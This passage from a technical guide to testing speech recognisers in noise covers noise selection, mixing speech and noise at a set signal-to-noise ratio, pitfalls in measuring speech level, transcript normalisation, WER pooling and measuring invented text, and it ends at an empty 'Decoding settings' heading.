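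Both terms come from research on people, and the second applies to a recogniser only by analogy, since a recogniser doesn't get distracted. It may, however, have no way to identify which voice the user wants transcribed. If it transcribes a phrase from a nearby table in the pub, it has recognised speech correctly, but the scoring program counts every word as an insertion. White noise contains no speech, though a recogniser can still output words that nobody said. A rise in insertions therefore suggests that background voices are getting into the transcript, but reading the extra words is a better check.

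It follows that a tester who finds more errors in pub noise than in white noise doesn't yet know why. The overlapping spectrum, the changes in loudness and the stray words could each be responsible. A few additional noises can separate them:

1. Speech-shaped noise has roughly the spectrum of chatter, but it is steady and contains no words. If it causes as many errors as the pub recording, the spectrum is probably enough to explain the result.
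2. The same noise with its loudness made to rise and fall like the pub recording's adds the quiet moments and the bursts.
3. The pub recording played backwards has exactly the same average spectrum and the same range of loudness, but no recognisable words. If the normal version causes many more errors, the words are the likely reason.

The third comparison is imperfect because natural sounds tend to start abruptly and fade slowly, and reversing them changes that. But it takes almost no extra work because it uses a file the tester already has.

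### Other noises and what they test

White noise is convenient because anyone can reproduce it without downloading a file, though it is rare outside electronics. The hiss of a cheap microphone and the rush of air from a vent come close, but most places where people use speech recognisers sound different. Pink noise is just as easy to generate and matches many natural backgrounds better. Testers can also choose from several public noise collections.

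| Noise | What it contains | What it is good for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-shaped noise | Random noise with the average spectrum of speech | Steady masking across all the frequencies of speech |
| Babble | Several voices mixed together, or a recorded crowd | Interference from other talkers |
| MUSAN | About six hours of noises such as dial tones, thunder and footsteps, with separate sets of music and speech | A wide variety of sounds, including background music |
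| ESC-50 | 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, from dog barks to chainsaws | Which everyday sounds cause the most errors |
| WHAM! | Recordings from restaurants, cafés, bars and parks in the San Francisco Bay Area | Social places, with many locations instead of one |
| DEMAND | Five-minute recordings of 18 places, including a kitchen, an office, a bus and a restaurant, each with 16 microphones | Longer stretches of ordinary background sound, and devices with several microphones |

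Reports should describe babble more exactly than they usually do. A mixture of two voices leaves long gaps and clear words, while a mixture of fifty is close to speech-shaped noise, so results are comparable only if reports give the number of voices and explain how the developers combined them. Testers can make babble from any collection of speech, but they should avoid using the same speakers for the babble and the test sentences. This overlap could occur if they add babble made from MUSAN to LibriSpeech sentences, because LibriSpeech and part of MUSAN's speech both come from LibriVox.

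Many of the sounds in ESC-50 are brief, and its developer padded the shorter clips to five seconds with silence, which counts towards the average noise power. If a dog barks for half a second of a five-second clip, the bark has ten times the clip's average power. At a nominal 10 dB, the SNR during the bark is about 0 dB and the rest of the utterance is clean. The recogniser may miss one or two words and get the others right. A continuous chainsaw sound at the same nominal SNR affects every word slightly. The two can produce the same WER even though a user would experience them very differently.

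WHAM! is the closest substitute for the ADT's pub file, and the better choice for claims about restaurants and bars in general. DEMAND has only one restaurant, though its five minutes allow much more variety than 30 seconds. A recogniser with a single microphone input needs only one of DEMAND's 16 channels. The others recorded the same event from a few centimetres away, so they do not count as extra recordings.

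White noise, speech-shaped noise and recordings from several restaurants would be a reasonable choice for a small test. White noise allows comparison with other published tests, the restaurant recordings represent a real setting, and speech-shaped noise helps to explain any difference between results in the other two. If the recogniser is meant for a specific setting, recordings from that setting should come first. A recogniser for delivery drivers, for example, is better tested in engine and road noise than in pub noise.

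### How many recordings to use

If a test uses 2,620 utterances but only one half-minute pub recording, its WER may be very precise for that recording, but adding utterances won't show how much the result would change in another pub. Pubs sound different depending on whether they have hard surfaces or carpets, and on noise sources such as clattering plates or a television.

This problem is larger the more the recordings differ. If WER at 0 dB varies between pub recordings with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average over K recordings has a standard error of about 5/√K points as an estimate for pubs in general, even with unlimited utterances.

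| Recordings | Uncertainty from the choice of recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 1.0 point |

The five points are an assumption, and a tester can replace them with the spread found in a small trial. The table shows why going from one recording to ten helps much more than going from ten to twenty. Ten is also easy to achieve, because the dataset that supplied the ADT's pub file has ten public restaurant recordings, all made in London for the same project. They would give a tester five minutes of noise instead of 30 seconds, with no change of source or format. Recordings from other cities would add more variety.

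The recordings have to be independent for this to work. Ten excerpts from one evening in one bar share the same room, the same music and many of the same voices, so they are much less useful than recordings from ten different bars. It also helps to report the WER for each recording, or at least the highest and lowest. An average of 20% could come from ten pubs that all gave about 20%, or from nine that gave 15% and one that gave 65%, and a developer would respond differently to each.

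To compare two recognisers fairly, both should get the same mixtures. A difficult recording then raises both error rates, and the difference between them is more stable than either rate alone. The reliability of the comparison depends on how much that difference varies between recordings. A recogniser's lead is much more convincing if it has the lower error rate in nine pubs out of ten than if the same average lead comes from a single pub.

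### Where in the recording to start

For each utterance, the program should choose a random recording and a random starting point within it. This spreads the loud moments over different words and uses the whole file. For an average test-clean utterance of 7.4 seconds, the noise can start anywhere in the first 22.6 seconds of a 30-second recording without repeating. Longer recordings are better for long utterances, because repeated noise has an audible jump where the end meets the beginning.

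The program should pick a random stretch of noise once for each utterance and reuse it at every SNR. If it picks a new stretch each time, a sentence may be mixed with quiet murmuring at 5 dB and a burst of laughter at 0 dB, and the curve will combine the effect of the level with the effect of the stretch. The tester should save the list of files and starting points, or the seed of the random number generator, so that other people can rebuild the same mixtures. White noise needs a saved seed too, although the choice of stretch matters less because any stretch is statistically like any other.

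Repeating the test with two or three seeds shows how much the choice of stretches of noise affects the result. If the WER changes by half a point between seeds, a half-point difference between two noises is not worth explaining.

### Keeping test noise out of the training data

Developers often add noise, commonly from MUSAN, to their training recordings to make a recogniser more robust. Testing such a recogniser with MUSAN can overstate how well it handles unfamiliar noise. Droppo and colleagues found that training on a mixture that included subway noise helped much more in subway noise than in restaurant noise.

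A recogniser may have been trained on the same kind of noise as the test, such as recordings of other restaurants, or on the same noise file. Training on the same kind of noise is legitimate and often desirable, because a recogniser that has learned to handle restaurants in general will be useful in a new one. Using the same file is a problem because the recogniser may have learned details of that recording, such as a particular voice or the hum of one refrigerator, that won't help anywhere else. White noise has no fixed file to learn, but training on any white noise can still make it an easy test.

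Someone who trains and tests their own recogniser can prevent overlap between the training and test noise by assigning each whole recording to one set before cutting it up. If the program cuts first and assigns the pieces at random, neighbouring seconds of the same recording will end up in both sets. WHAM! comes with separate training and test portions. ESC-50 comes in five parts, with clips from the same original recording kept in the same part, so a tester can reserve one part for testing.

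If somebody else trained the recogniser, it is harder to be sure that the training data didn't include the ADT's pub file, which has been freely available since 2013. Companies often don't publish a full list of their training data. The most reliable solution is to make new recordings. A phone is good enough if the user turns off its noise suppression, which would otherwise remove some of the sound the test needs. A few minutes in each of ten cafés would be enough for most purposes, as long as the tester checks the local rules on recording strangers and discards passages with intelligible private conversation.

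As with newly recorded speech, the tester can compare results on the new and public noise recordings. If one recogniser does much better in the Audio Degradation Toolbox's pub noise than in the new café noise, and its competitors do not, it may have been trained on the public file. If all the recognisers do worse in the café noise, that noise is probably harder to recognise speech in.

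## Mixing speech and noise at a set signal-to-noise ratio

The mixing program calculates how far to turn the noise up or down before adding it to the clean utterance. This calculation takes one line, and mistakes are more likely in what the program measures beforehand and what it does to the file afterwards.

### The scaling factor

The program multiplies every noise sample by a constant, g, which multiplies the noise power by g². The SNR of the mixture is then

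SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (P_speech / (g² × P_noise))

and solving for g gives

g = √(P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)))

Sacchi's *Adding noise with a desired signal-to-noise ratio* derives this factor for signals of any kind. *torchaudio.functional.add_noise* gives the same formula for a ready-made function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Programmers often describe the strength of a recording by its root-mean-square (RMS) level, which is the square root of its power. For example, an utterance with an RMS of 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, has a power of 0.0025. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise must have a tenth of that power, 0.00025, which is an RMS of 0.0158. The ADT's white noise, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, has a power of 1/12 and an RMS of 0.289. The factor g is therefore 0.0158 / 0.289, or about 0.055.

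| SNR | RMS that the noise needs | g for the ADT's white noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| 20 dB | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 10 dB | 0.0158 | 0.055 |
| 0 dB | 0.05 | 0.173 |
| −10 dB | 0.158 | 0.548 |

These factors apply only to this utterance. Louder speech needs a larger g for the same SNR, and the pub recording needs different values because it has a different RMS.

### The toolbox's mixing code

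The ADT uses one mixing function, by Ewert, for both white noise and pub noise. Its main steps are:

1. It builds a noise track with the sampling rate and length of the speech.
2. It adds up the squared samples of the speech and, separately, of the noise track. These are totals, not averages, but the two tracks have the same length, so the ratio is the same.
3. It calculates g with the formula above. The code calls it "scaler".
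4. It multiplies the noise track by g and adds it to the speech, which keeps its original level.
5. Unless the user switches this off, it rescales the finished mixture so that its largest sample is 0.999.

The function also accepts an SNR of plus or minus infinity. At plus infinity, it returns the speech without noise but still applies the last step, so the clean baseline gets the same treatment as the noisy files. At minus infinity, it returns only the noise. Running a recogniser on pub noise alone quickly shows whether it transcribes the background voices.

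The second step measures the power of only the stretch of noise that will be mixed with the utterance. Every mixture then has exactly the requested SNR, but the program turns quiet stretches of pub noise up and loud ones down. A tester who wants to keep the noise's natural variation in loudness can instead measure the whole recording once and use that power for every utterance. Some mixtures will then have a lower SNR than requested, and others a higher one.

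In the first version of the code that matthiasm uploaded, in August 2013, the white-noise function passes an empty array to the mixing function instead of the speech, so it returns no audio. Most mixing mistakes are harder to spot because they produce a file that sounds plausible but has the wrong SNR.

### Checking the mixture

Subtracting the clean utterance from the mixture leaves the scaled noise, so the SNR can be recalculated as a check. In the example above, the noise should have an RMS of 0.0158 and the SNR should be 10 dB. The Matlab tool addnoise runs this check itself. According to its release notes, hosted by MathWorks, it stops if the measured SNR differs from the requested one by more than a set tolerance, which works out at about 0.00002 dB for a 10 dB mixture. Files saved as ordinary 16-bit audio need a looser limit, because saving rounds every sample.

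The subtraction works only if the speech has the same level in both files. If the last step of the ADT's function multiplied the mixture by three, subtracting the original speech would leave twice the speech plus three times the noise, and the check would give an SNR of −6.9 dB for a correct 10 dB mixture. The tester can switch off the rescaling during the check or divide the mixture by the same factor before subtracting. Sacchi's code makes the check easier by returning the scaled noise separately from the mixture.

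### What counts as the speech level

Sacchi warns that people often confuse different definitions of SNR, and advises choosing one and stating it. With speech, the main difficulty is the pauses. If 30% of a clip is silent, the power over the whole clip is 70% of the power during speech. The difference is

10 × log₁₀ (1 / 0.7) = 1.5 dB

If about 30% of a clip is silent, a program that measures only the speech will add 1.5 dB more noise than one that measures the whole clip, but both will label the result as having a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. If half the clip is silent, the difference is 3 dB.

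This matters most where the WER rises steeply as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. For Droppo and colleagues' digit recogniser in restaurant noise, the WER rose by about six points per decibel between 5 and 0 dB, so a shift of 1.5 dB in that range changes the WER by about nine points. Between 20 and 15 dB, the same shift changes it by less than one point.

The ADT measures the whole clip. OpenAI's Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), bases the noise level on "the signal power of individual examples" and doesn't mention pauses. In *Moonshine*, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) tested a family of small recognisers for live captions and voice commands, and removed the quiet sections before measuring the speech level. If the Whisper test measured whole clips, its 10 dB is milder than Moonshine's, and the two papers' curves can't be compared without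 a correction.

Other groups also leave out the pauses when they measure speech power. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* (2016), a study of software that detects faked voices, did so because many of its files contained silence. ESPnet, an open toolkit for speech research, has a power-based silence detector, and a copy of its code on Hugging Face averages the speech power over the non-silent parts. The detector's default threshold is 0.01, and its window is 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. *Analysis of DNN Speech Signal Enhancement for Robust Speaker Recognition* (2018) measured both the speech and the noise only where a detector found speech. Measuring the noise this way makes no difference to the level of a steady hiss, but in a pub it leaves a crash of plates during a pause out of the noise level.

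Speech detectors differ in which gaps they count as pauses. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a standard for this, P.56, which its *Objective measurement of active speech level* (2026) presents as a reference for comparing other methods. According to *Measuring Speech Activity*, the standard leaves out pauses between phrases and pauses for emphasis, because they don't affect how loud the speech seems. It keeps the short gaps that occur inside any utterance. In outline, the method smooths the waveform into a loudness curve and counts a moment as speech if the curve is above a threshold, or was above it within the last fifth of a second. It then gives an active speech level and an activity factor, the fraction of the clip that counts as speech.

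*Contribution of Coincidence Detection to Speech Segregation in Noisy Environments* (2024) used method B of ITU's P.56 standard to mix 30 sentences with car noise, white noise and babble at −15 to 15 dB. Free code for P.56 is available as the "speech voltmeter" listed in ITU's *STL manual*. ITU now lists a July 2026 edition of the standard as in force, replacing the 2011 edition, so a test report should name the edition used.

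For a test that measures speech only, P.56 is better than a home-made detector because other teams can run the same one. A tester who wants to compare results with other ADT mixtures should measure the whole clip and also report the average activity factor, so that readers can convert approximately between the two definitions.

Some definitions of SNR also weight the frequencies. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* passed the speech and the noise through an A-weighting filter, which imitates the ear's lower sensitivity to deep sounds, before comparing their energies. The filter reduces a 100 Hz rumble by about 19 dB, so the program has to make the rumble much louder to reach a given SNR. The study notes this effect for noise recorded in a Volvo, which was mostly low-frequency. At a weighted SNR of 10 dB, such a mixture can have an unweighted SNR below 0 dB.

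Another option is segmental SNR, which Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, describe as the average of the energy ratios in short frames. They consider it closer to human hearing than a single ratio for the whole clip. Suppose that speech has a power of 1.98 in one half of a clip and 0.02 in the other, with steady noise at 0.1. The overall SNR is 10 dB, but the two halves have SNRs of 13 dB and −7 dB, so the segmental SNR is only 3 dB. Silent frames would lower the average without bound, so programs usually limit the value for each frame. Pizarro and colleagues used segmental SNR to measure the disturbance in audio that attackers had altered to fool a recogniser. It is less convenient for setting the level in a noise test, because the result depends on the frame length and the limits.

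### Software that misses its label

Even with a clear definition, a program can produce a different SNR from the one the tester typed in. For example, SpeechBrain, another open toolkit, changed its definition between versions. *speech augmentation* (Plantinga, 2020) set the noise from the average amplitude of the speech, which *signal processing* (Plantinga, Grondin and colleagues, 2020) calculated as the mean of the absolute sample values. In the current version, *Source code for speechbrain.augment.time_domain* (Plantinga, Ravanelli and Dumoulin Bertucci) uses the RMS instead.

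The old method added too little noise because it gave less weight to peaks, and speech has higher peaks relative to its average than white noise does. Engineers often model speech samples with a sharply peaked curve called a Laplace distribution. Under that model, a setting of 10 dB produced a true SNR of about 11 dB for continuous speech and 12.6 dB for a clip with 30% silence. Two laboratories could have used the same toolkit and setting but tested at different noise levels.

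Padding causes another error. Programs often process utterances in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. PyTorch's function has an optional setting for the real lengths. If the tester leaves it out, the function includes the noise over the padding when it measures the noise, while the zeros add nothing to the speech. For a five-second utterance in a ten-second slot, the SNR over the real five seconds is then 3 dB higher than the label.

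Adding white noise at 44,100 samples per second, before the conversion to 16,000, causes a 4.4 dB error in the signal-to-noise ratio. The error grows to 4.8 dB with VCTK's studio recordings, which are sampled at 48,000. Pub noise has much less of its power above 8,000 Hz, so the conversion removes less of it. The mistake therefore moves the white-noise curve sideways and leaves the pub-noise curve almost in place, which makes white noise look less harmful than it is. Ewert's function avoids the problem if the speech is already at the recogniser's rate, as LibriSpeech is, because it converts the noise before measuring it.

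The table shows what a label of 10 dB can mean for one clip with 30% silence and added white noise. The right-hand column gives the SNR over the whole clip, without padding, at 16,000 samples per second.

| How the program set the noise | Resulting SNR |
|---|---|
| Power during speech only | 8.5 dB |
| Power over the whole clip | 10.0 dB |
| Mean absolute sample value | 12.6 dB |
| Whole clip, with padding that doubled its length | 13.0 dB |
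| Whole clip, mixed at 44,100 samples per second | 14.4 dB |

### One noise level per utterance or for the whole test set

The Whisper test and the ADT set the noise level separately for each utterance, so a quiet speaker gets quiet noise. A test can instead use one noise level for the whole test set. If three speakers have an RMS of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, noise with an RMS of 0.0158 gives them SNRs of 4, 10 and 16 dB.

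A fixed noise level is closer to a real room, where the background noise doesn't change with the speaker's loudness. But it makes the WER curve harder to interpret, because the SNR then varies between utterances, and a drop in SNR raises WER more than an equal rise lowers it. In restaurant noise, Droppo and colleagues' recogniser had a WER of 7.1% at 10 dB. Its WER would be 9.7% on a test set split equally between 15, 10 and 5 dB, although the average SNR is the same. Loudness differences between LibriSpeech readers also depend on their microphones and recording settings, so they are a poor guide to how loudly people speak. For LibriSpeech, it is usually better to set the noise level separately for each utterance.

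### Clipping and loudness

Ordinary audio files can't store samples beyond −1 and 1. If the sum of speech and noise goes past those limits, the program cuts off the peaks, which is called clipping. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* warns that this can happen especially at low SNRs, where the noise is strong. Clipping distorts the speech, so the test no longer measures only the effect of added noise.

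The type of white noise affects how many samples exceed the limits. For speech with an RMS of 0.1 at −10 dB, the noise has an RMS of 0.316. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 0.16% of its samples exceed the limits before the speech is added, or roughly 190 in an average test-clean utterance. The ADT uses a uniform distribution, whose values never exceed 1.73 times their RMS, so its noise would peak at 0.55.

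Rescaling the whole mixture prevents clipping without changing the SNR, provided the program does it before saving the file, but it changes the loudness. Suppose an utterance has an RMS of 0.05 and a peak of 0.5. The last step of the ADT's function roughly doubles the amplitude of the clean version, to an RMS of 0.1. If a dropped plate in the pub pushes one sample of the mixture to 1.5, the same step reduces the speech in the mixture to an RMS of 0.033, about 9.5 dB quieter than in the clean file. SpeechBrain also changes the loudness, because it lowers the speech level as it raises the noise level. The speech loses 2.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB and 6 dB at an SNR of 0 dB.

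Some recognisers are sensitive to changes in loudness. Jeffries and colleagues noticed that Whisper's accuracy varied with the level of the speech, and tested Moonshine Base on LibriSpeech test-clean at many volumes. Moonshine made fewer errors than the comparable Whisper model over most of the range, and its WER rose above Whisper's only when they reduced the audio by more than 40 dB (multiplying each sample by less than 0.01). A change of 10 dB is much smaller, so it probably has little effect on the comparison between these two models. The test covered only this pair, though, and other recognisers may be more sensitive.

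The tester can easily rule this problem out by multiplying every file, including the clean ones, by one constant small enough to keep the loudest mixture from clipping. The speech then has the same loudness at every SNR. Running the clean set at two volumes will show whether the recogniser is sensitive to loudness.

### Choosing the range and the steps

If the recogniser is for a particular product, the tester can measure the SNR while people use it. Jeffries and colleagues did this for an application on a tablet whose fan grew noisy under load. In user studies, the SNR was between 9 and 17 dB, depending on the speaker. They added the fan noise to test-clean at a range of SNRs. Moonshine Base lost accuracy at a similar rate to Whisper and had a lower WER at every SNR.

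The result is relevant to that tablet, but it is weaker evidence that Moonshine is better in noise generally, because the fan is a single, steady noise. Moonshine was also trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings, which are audiobooks. Without added noise, its WER on LibriSpeech test-clean was 3.23% against Whisper's 4.25%, while their averages over eight datasets were almost equal, at 10.07% and 10.32%. Some of Moonshine's lead in fan noise may therefore come from familiarity with audiobooks.

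Most published measurements of SNR in daily life come from research on hearing aids. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* describes recordings by 20 hearing-aid users who wore microphones on their heads. The SNR was 8 to 12 dB when background noise was a moderate 55 to 60 dBA (A-weighted decibels), and near zero or negative when the noise was above 75 dBA. *How Neuroscience Relates to Hearing Aid Amplification* quotes older values, from −2 dB outside the home to 9 dB inside urban homes.

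Other studies found somewhat lower SNRs to be common. According to *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids*, the distribution of SNRs in one set of field recordings had a peak between 2 and 6 dB. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* used such field data to choose SNRs of 4, 10 and 20 dB for its hard, medium and easy conditions in café noise. It took 4 dB as the most common SNR when older adults with hearing loss listen to speech in noisy situations.

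These figures describe the sound at a listener's ear, and a phone near the speaker's mouth gets a much better signal. In open air, speech gains about 6 dB each time the distance halves, while the background stays the same. Moving a microphone from one metre to ten centimetres raises the SNR by 20 dB, so a conversation at 4 dB could reach a phone at 24 dB. *SPRAAKLAB*, a study of a mobile speech laboratory, measured an SNR of 34.5 dB for a live speaker at a festival with a background of about 72 dBA. A recording played through a loudspeaker there reached only 20.3 dB. The right range of SNRs for a test therefore depends on where the microphone will be as well as how noisy the place is.

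A range from 20 to 0 dB covers most of the conditions in the hearing studies. Levels of −5 and −10 dB are rarer in daily life, but they help show where each recogniser fails. A test at 40 dB is less informative because the clean speech already contains noise, but it allows a comparison with the Whisper test.

Steps of 5 dB are small enough for most of the curve. Where the WER rises by more than about ten percentage points from one level to the next, adding a level halfway between them shows more precisely how quickly the recogniser fails. A trial with 100 utterances at 10 dB steps is enough to find that region. It also saves computing time, since running all of test-clean with two noises at eight levels each, plus the clean run, means processing about 92 hours of audio.

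Tools that choose the SNR at random are better suited to training than to testing. By default, audiomentations' *AddGaussianSNR* picks a value uniformly between 5 and 40 dB. Only one clip in seven would fall below 10 dB, and none below 5 dB, so the average WER would be a poor measure of performance in heavy noise.

### What to report

Another team can rebuild the mixtures if the report gives:

- the speech files, the noise files and the starting points, or the random seed and the program that used it
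- the definition of the speech level, including whether it covers pauses, any silence detector and its threshold, and any frequency weighting
- whether the tester set the noise for each utterance or for the whole test set, and measured the noise over the stretch used or the whole recording
- the sampling rate at the moment of mixing, and any conversion afterwards
- any rescaling of the finished files, the file format and the number of clipped samples
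- the list of SNRs, with the values measured after mixing
- the name and version of the mixing software

Publishing the script covers most of this. A table of g values for each utterance and SNR is also worth including, because another team can compare its own values with these and find a mismatch before running a recogniser.

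## Scoring the transcripts and comparing the curves

A transcript can differ from the reference without being wrong, and recognisers that fail in very different ways can have the same WER, so the tester must choose the scoring rules before comparing degradation curves.

### Text normalisation

LibriSpeech's reference transcripts are in capital letters, with no punctuation and numbers written as words, but many recent recognisers output ordinary written English. A scoring program treats "DINNER" and "Dinner." as different words, so testers first pass both texts through a normaliser, which puts them into a common form. A simple normaliser lowercases everything and deletes punctuation. A more thorough one also expands contractions, converts numbers and standardises spelling.

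Numbers cause some of the largest scoring errors. If the reference is "sixty eight million dollars" and the recogniser writes "$68 million", a simple normaliser leaves one substitution and two deletions in four reference words, so a correct transcript gets a WER of 75%. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in simulated air traffic control speech, where recognisers wrote "23" and the reference had "two three". Whisper Large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% on those recordings, which overstates how badly it transcribed them.

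OpenAI's researchers wrote a normaliser for *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* by looking for harmless differences that raised Whisper's WER. It cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. Because this method might favour Whisper, they compared their normaliser with one that the FairSpeech project had developed independently. On most datasets, the choice of normaliser made little difference to how Whisper compared with other open recognisers. On three datasets, OpenAI's version lowered Whisper's WER significantly more than the other recognisers'. In CallHome and Switchboard, which contain telephone conversations, it treated "you're" and "you are" as equal. In the *Wall Street Journal* readings, it matched sums of money in figures with the same sums in words.

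Each of these rules is reasonable, because both forms are correct. But the researchers found them by inspecting one recogniser's output, so the rules remove that recogniser's quirks and may leave those of its competitors, which biases the comparison. LibriSpeech is not among the three exceptions, so the effect is probably small in a noise test that uses test-clean. A tester can check by scoring all the transcripts with two normalisers and, if the ranking changes, reading the mismatched words.

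Punctuation can also put some recognisers at a disadvantage. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), two older recognisers that output no punctuation, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when punctuation was left in the texts. The same study also used each recogniser's transcript of the clean audio as the reference, as a tester without human transcripts might. Accuracy rose by roughly two points, because a recogniser's transcripts tend to match its own earlier output.

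Formatting mismatches affect the whole degradation curve. If a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong in clean speech and 20% wrong at 5 dB, and mismatches add three points to both, the measured WERs are 5% and 23%. The rise of 18 points is still correct, but the ratio of noisy to clean WER falls from 10 to 4.6. In heavy noise, though, mismatches add fewer errors because a word the recogniser already got wrong can't count as an error twice, so the measured rise is slightly too small.

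### Pooling errors or averaging utterances

The standard, pooled WER for a test set is the total number of errors in all the utterances divided by the total number of reference words. The alternative is to calculate a WER for each utterance and average the results. Suppose one utterance has 20 words and one error, and another has two words and two errors. The pooled WER is 3/22, or 13.6%, while the average of 5% and 100% is 52.5%.

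Averaging the WERs of individual utterances gives a two-word utterance as much weight as a long sentence. Scores for short clips can also be coarse. In the recordings of company earnings calls in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), the WERs of individual clips cluster at multiples of 100% because many clips contain only a few words.

Repetition makes the problem worse. De Oliveira and colleagues found a Whisper transcript that repeated itself so often that its WER was 2,161%. That one file would add 3.2 points to the average over the 676 files in their test set. They limited the WER of each file to 100%. Without this limit, the correlation between one Whisper model's average scores and those of human listeners, across seven types of audio, fell from 0.99 to 0.50. Taking the median is another solution, but in mild noise the median utterance often has no errors, so a median curve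 would stay at zero while errors accumulated in other utterances.

Pooling reduces the influence of a single bad file but does not eliminate it. Test-clean has about 52,600 reference words, so a loop that adds 200 words to one transcript raises the pooled WER by 0.4 points, enough to reverse the order of two good recognisers at 30 dB. Pooled WER is still the best main score because other published results use it. Reporting a limited score alongside it would show how much a few runaway transcripts contribute to the pooled figure.

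### Why the error types matter at low SNR

The following transcripts of a 100-word passage all have a WER of 100%.

| What the recogniser outputs | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 words of fluent text on another subject | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 correct words, 30 wrong ones and a phrase that repeats for 70 more | 30 | 0 | 70 |

A user can see that the blank transcript needs redoing, and can use the third after deleting the repeated phrase. The fluent transcript is the most dangerous, because a reader who never hears the recording has no reason to doubt it.

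Separate rates for the three error types show much of this. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated these rates for speech that had noise added at SNRs from −2.5 to 17.5 dB and was then processed by noise-removal software. Of the recognisers tested, Whisper models had the fewest deletions and the most insertions at low SNRs. *NLE* (2026) reports a similar contrast on meetings recorded with a distant microphone, where a recogniser that used a language model to write its text piece by piece produced many more insertions. The paper's own system, which edits a complete draft instead, had the most deletions on average across all the test sets.

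Even at a low WER, two systems with equal scores can make different mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares two dictation systems with WERs of 8.3% and 8.2% on quiet English speech. The first system's rate of missed words was 0.9 percentage points higher than the second's, and its rate of added words was 1.1 points lower.

Insertions alone are a poor measure of invented text, which researchers call hallucination. The scoring program pairs invented words with spoken ones wherever it can to keep the count of changes low. Atwany and colleagues give an example in which the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper output "Thank you." The program counts two substitutions, one deletion and no insertions, even though the whole transcript is invented.

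### Measuring invented text in noise

To count such cases, Atwany and colleagues ran 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of several datasets, including LibriSpeech test recordings and a noisy version of them. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each output with the reference and flag invented text. Their hallucination error rate is the share of clips with invented text.

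| Recogniser | WER, clean | WER, noisy | Invented text, clean | Invented text, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| HuBERT Large | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| SeamlessM4T Large | 3.4% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Whisper Tiny | 7.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |

Whisper Tiny's WER rose by less than half, but its rate of invented text quadrupled. SeamlessM4T's WER nearly doubled and its rate of invented text rose sixfold. The smallest rates are unreliable, because 0.1% of 1,000 clips is one clip. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of outputs with many errors, the language model agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. The large increases are therefore more convincing than small differences between recognisers.

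Invented text is much more common when a recording contains long stretches without speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper Large-v3 on 301,317 files containing only noise, everyday sounds or silence, and it output text for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles.

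They then took 80 clips, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper transcribed correctly. They added sounds before the speech, after it or both, at an SNR of 9 dB. In one version the sounds also continued under the speech. The researchers counted a transcript as having invented text if it contained repetition or a phrase from a list of Whisper's common inventions.

| Length of added sound | Sound only around the speech | Sound also under the speech |
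|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

The length of the gaps made a very large difference at this SNR, whereas noise under the speech made almost none. Part of the increase arises because Whisper has to process files longer than 30 seconds in several windows. The count also leaves out invented text that is neither repetitive nor on the list.

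Most test-clean utterances are short and have no long gaps, so the usual noise test will rarely trigger this failure. A meeting in a pub has many pauses with only background noise. A tester can cover this case by adding ten seconds of the same noise before and after some utterances and reporting the results for those utterances separately.

A recogniser's WER on clean speech does not indicate how likely it is to output words when there is no speech. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran 15 recognisers on 630 clips without speech and counted how often each one output words.

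| Recogniser | WER on test-clean | Speech-free clips that produced words |
|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 1.4% | 77.5% |
| Conformer-RNN-T | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 2.0% | 77.0% |
| Whisper Base | 5.0% | 99.7% |

The recognisers with high rates generate text one piece at a time until they output an end marker, and they often start generating text when they should output the marker immediately. Conformer-RNN-T and wav2vec 2.0 can output a "blank" for each short slice of sound. When these two types output text for noise, it is usually a short fragment rather than a fluent sentence.

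Stopping a recogniser from inventing words can make it miss spoken ones. Borodin and colleagues retrained the part of Whisper Small that scores the end marker, then tested the model on separate recordings. The share of speech-free clips that produced words fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the number of spoken words the model missed rose from 1.6 to 33 per minute, and it returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips and 42.7% of low-SNR ones. A developer who measured only invented text would overlook this problem, but in a noise test the deletion rate at low SNR would reveal it.

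### Decoding settings

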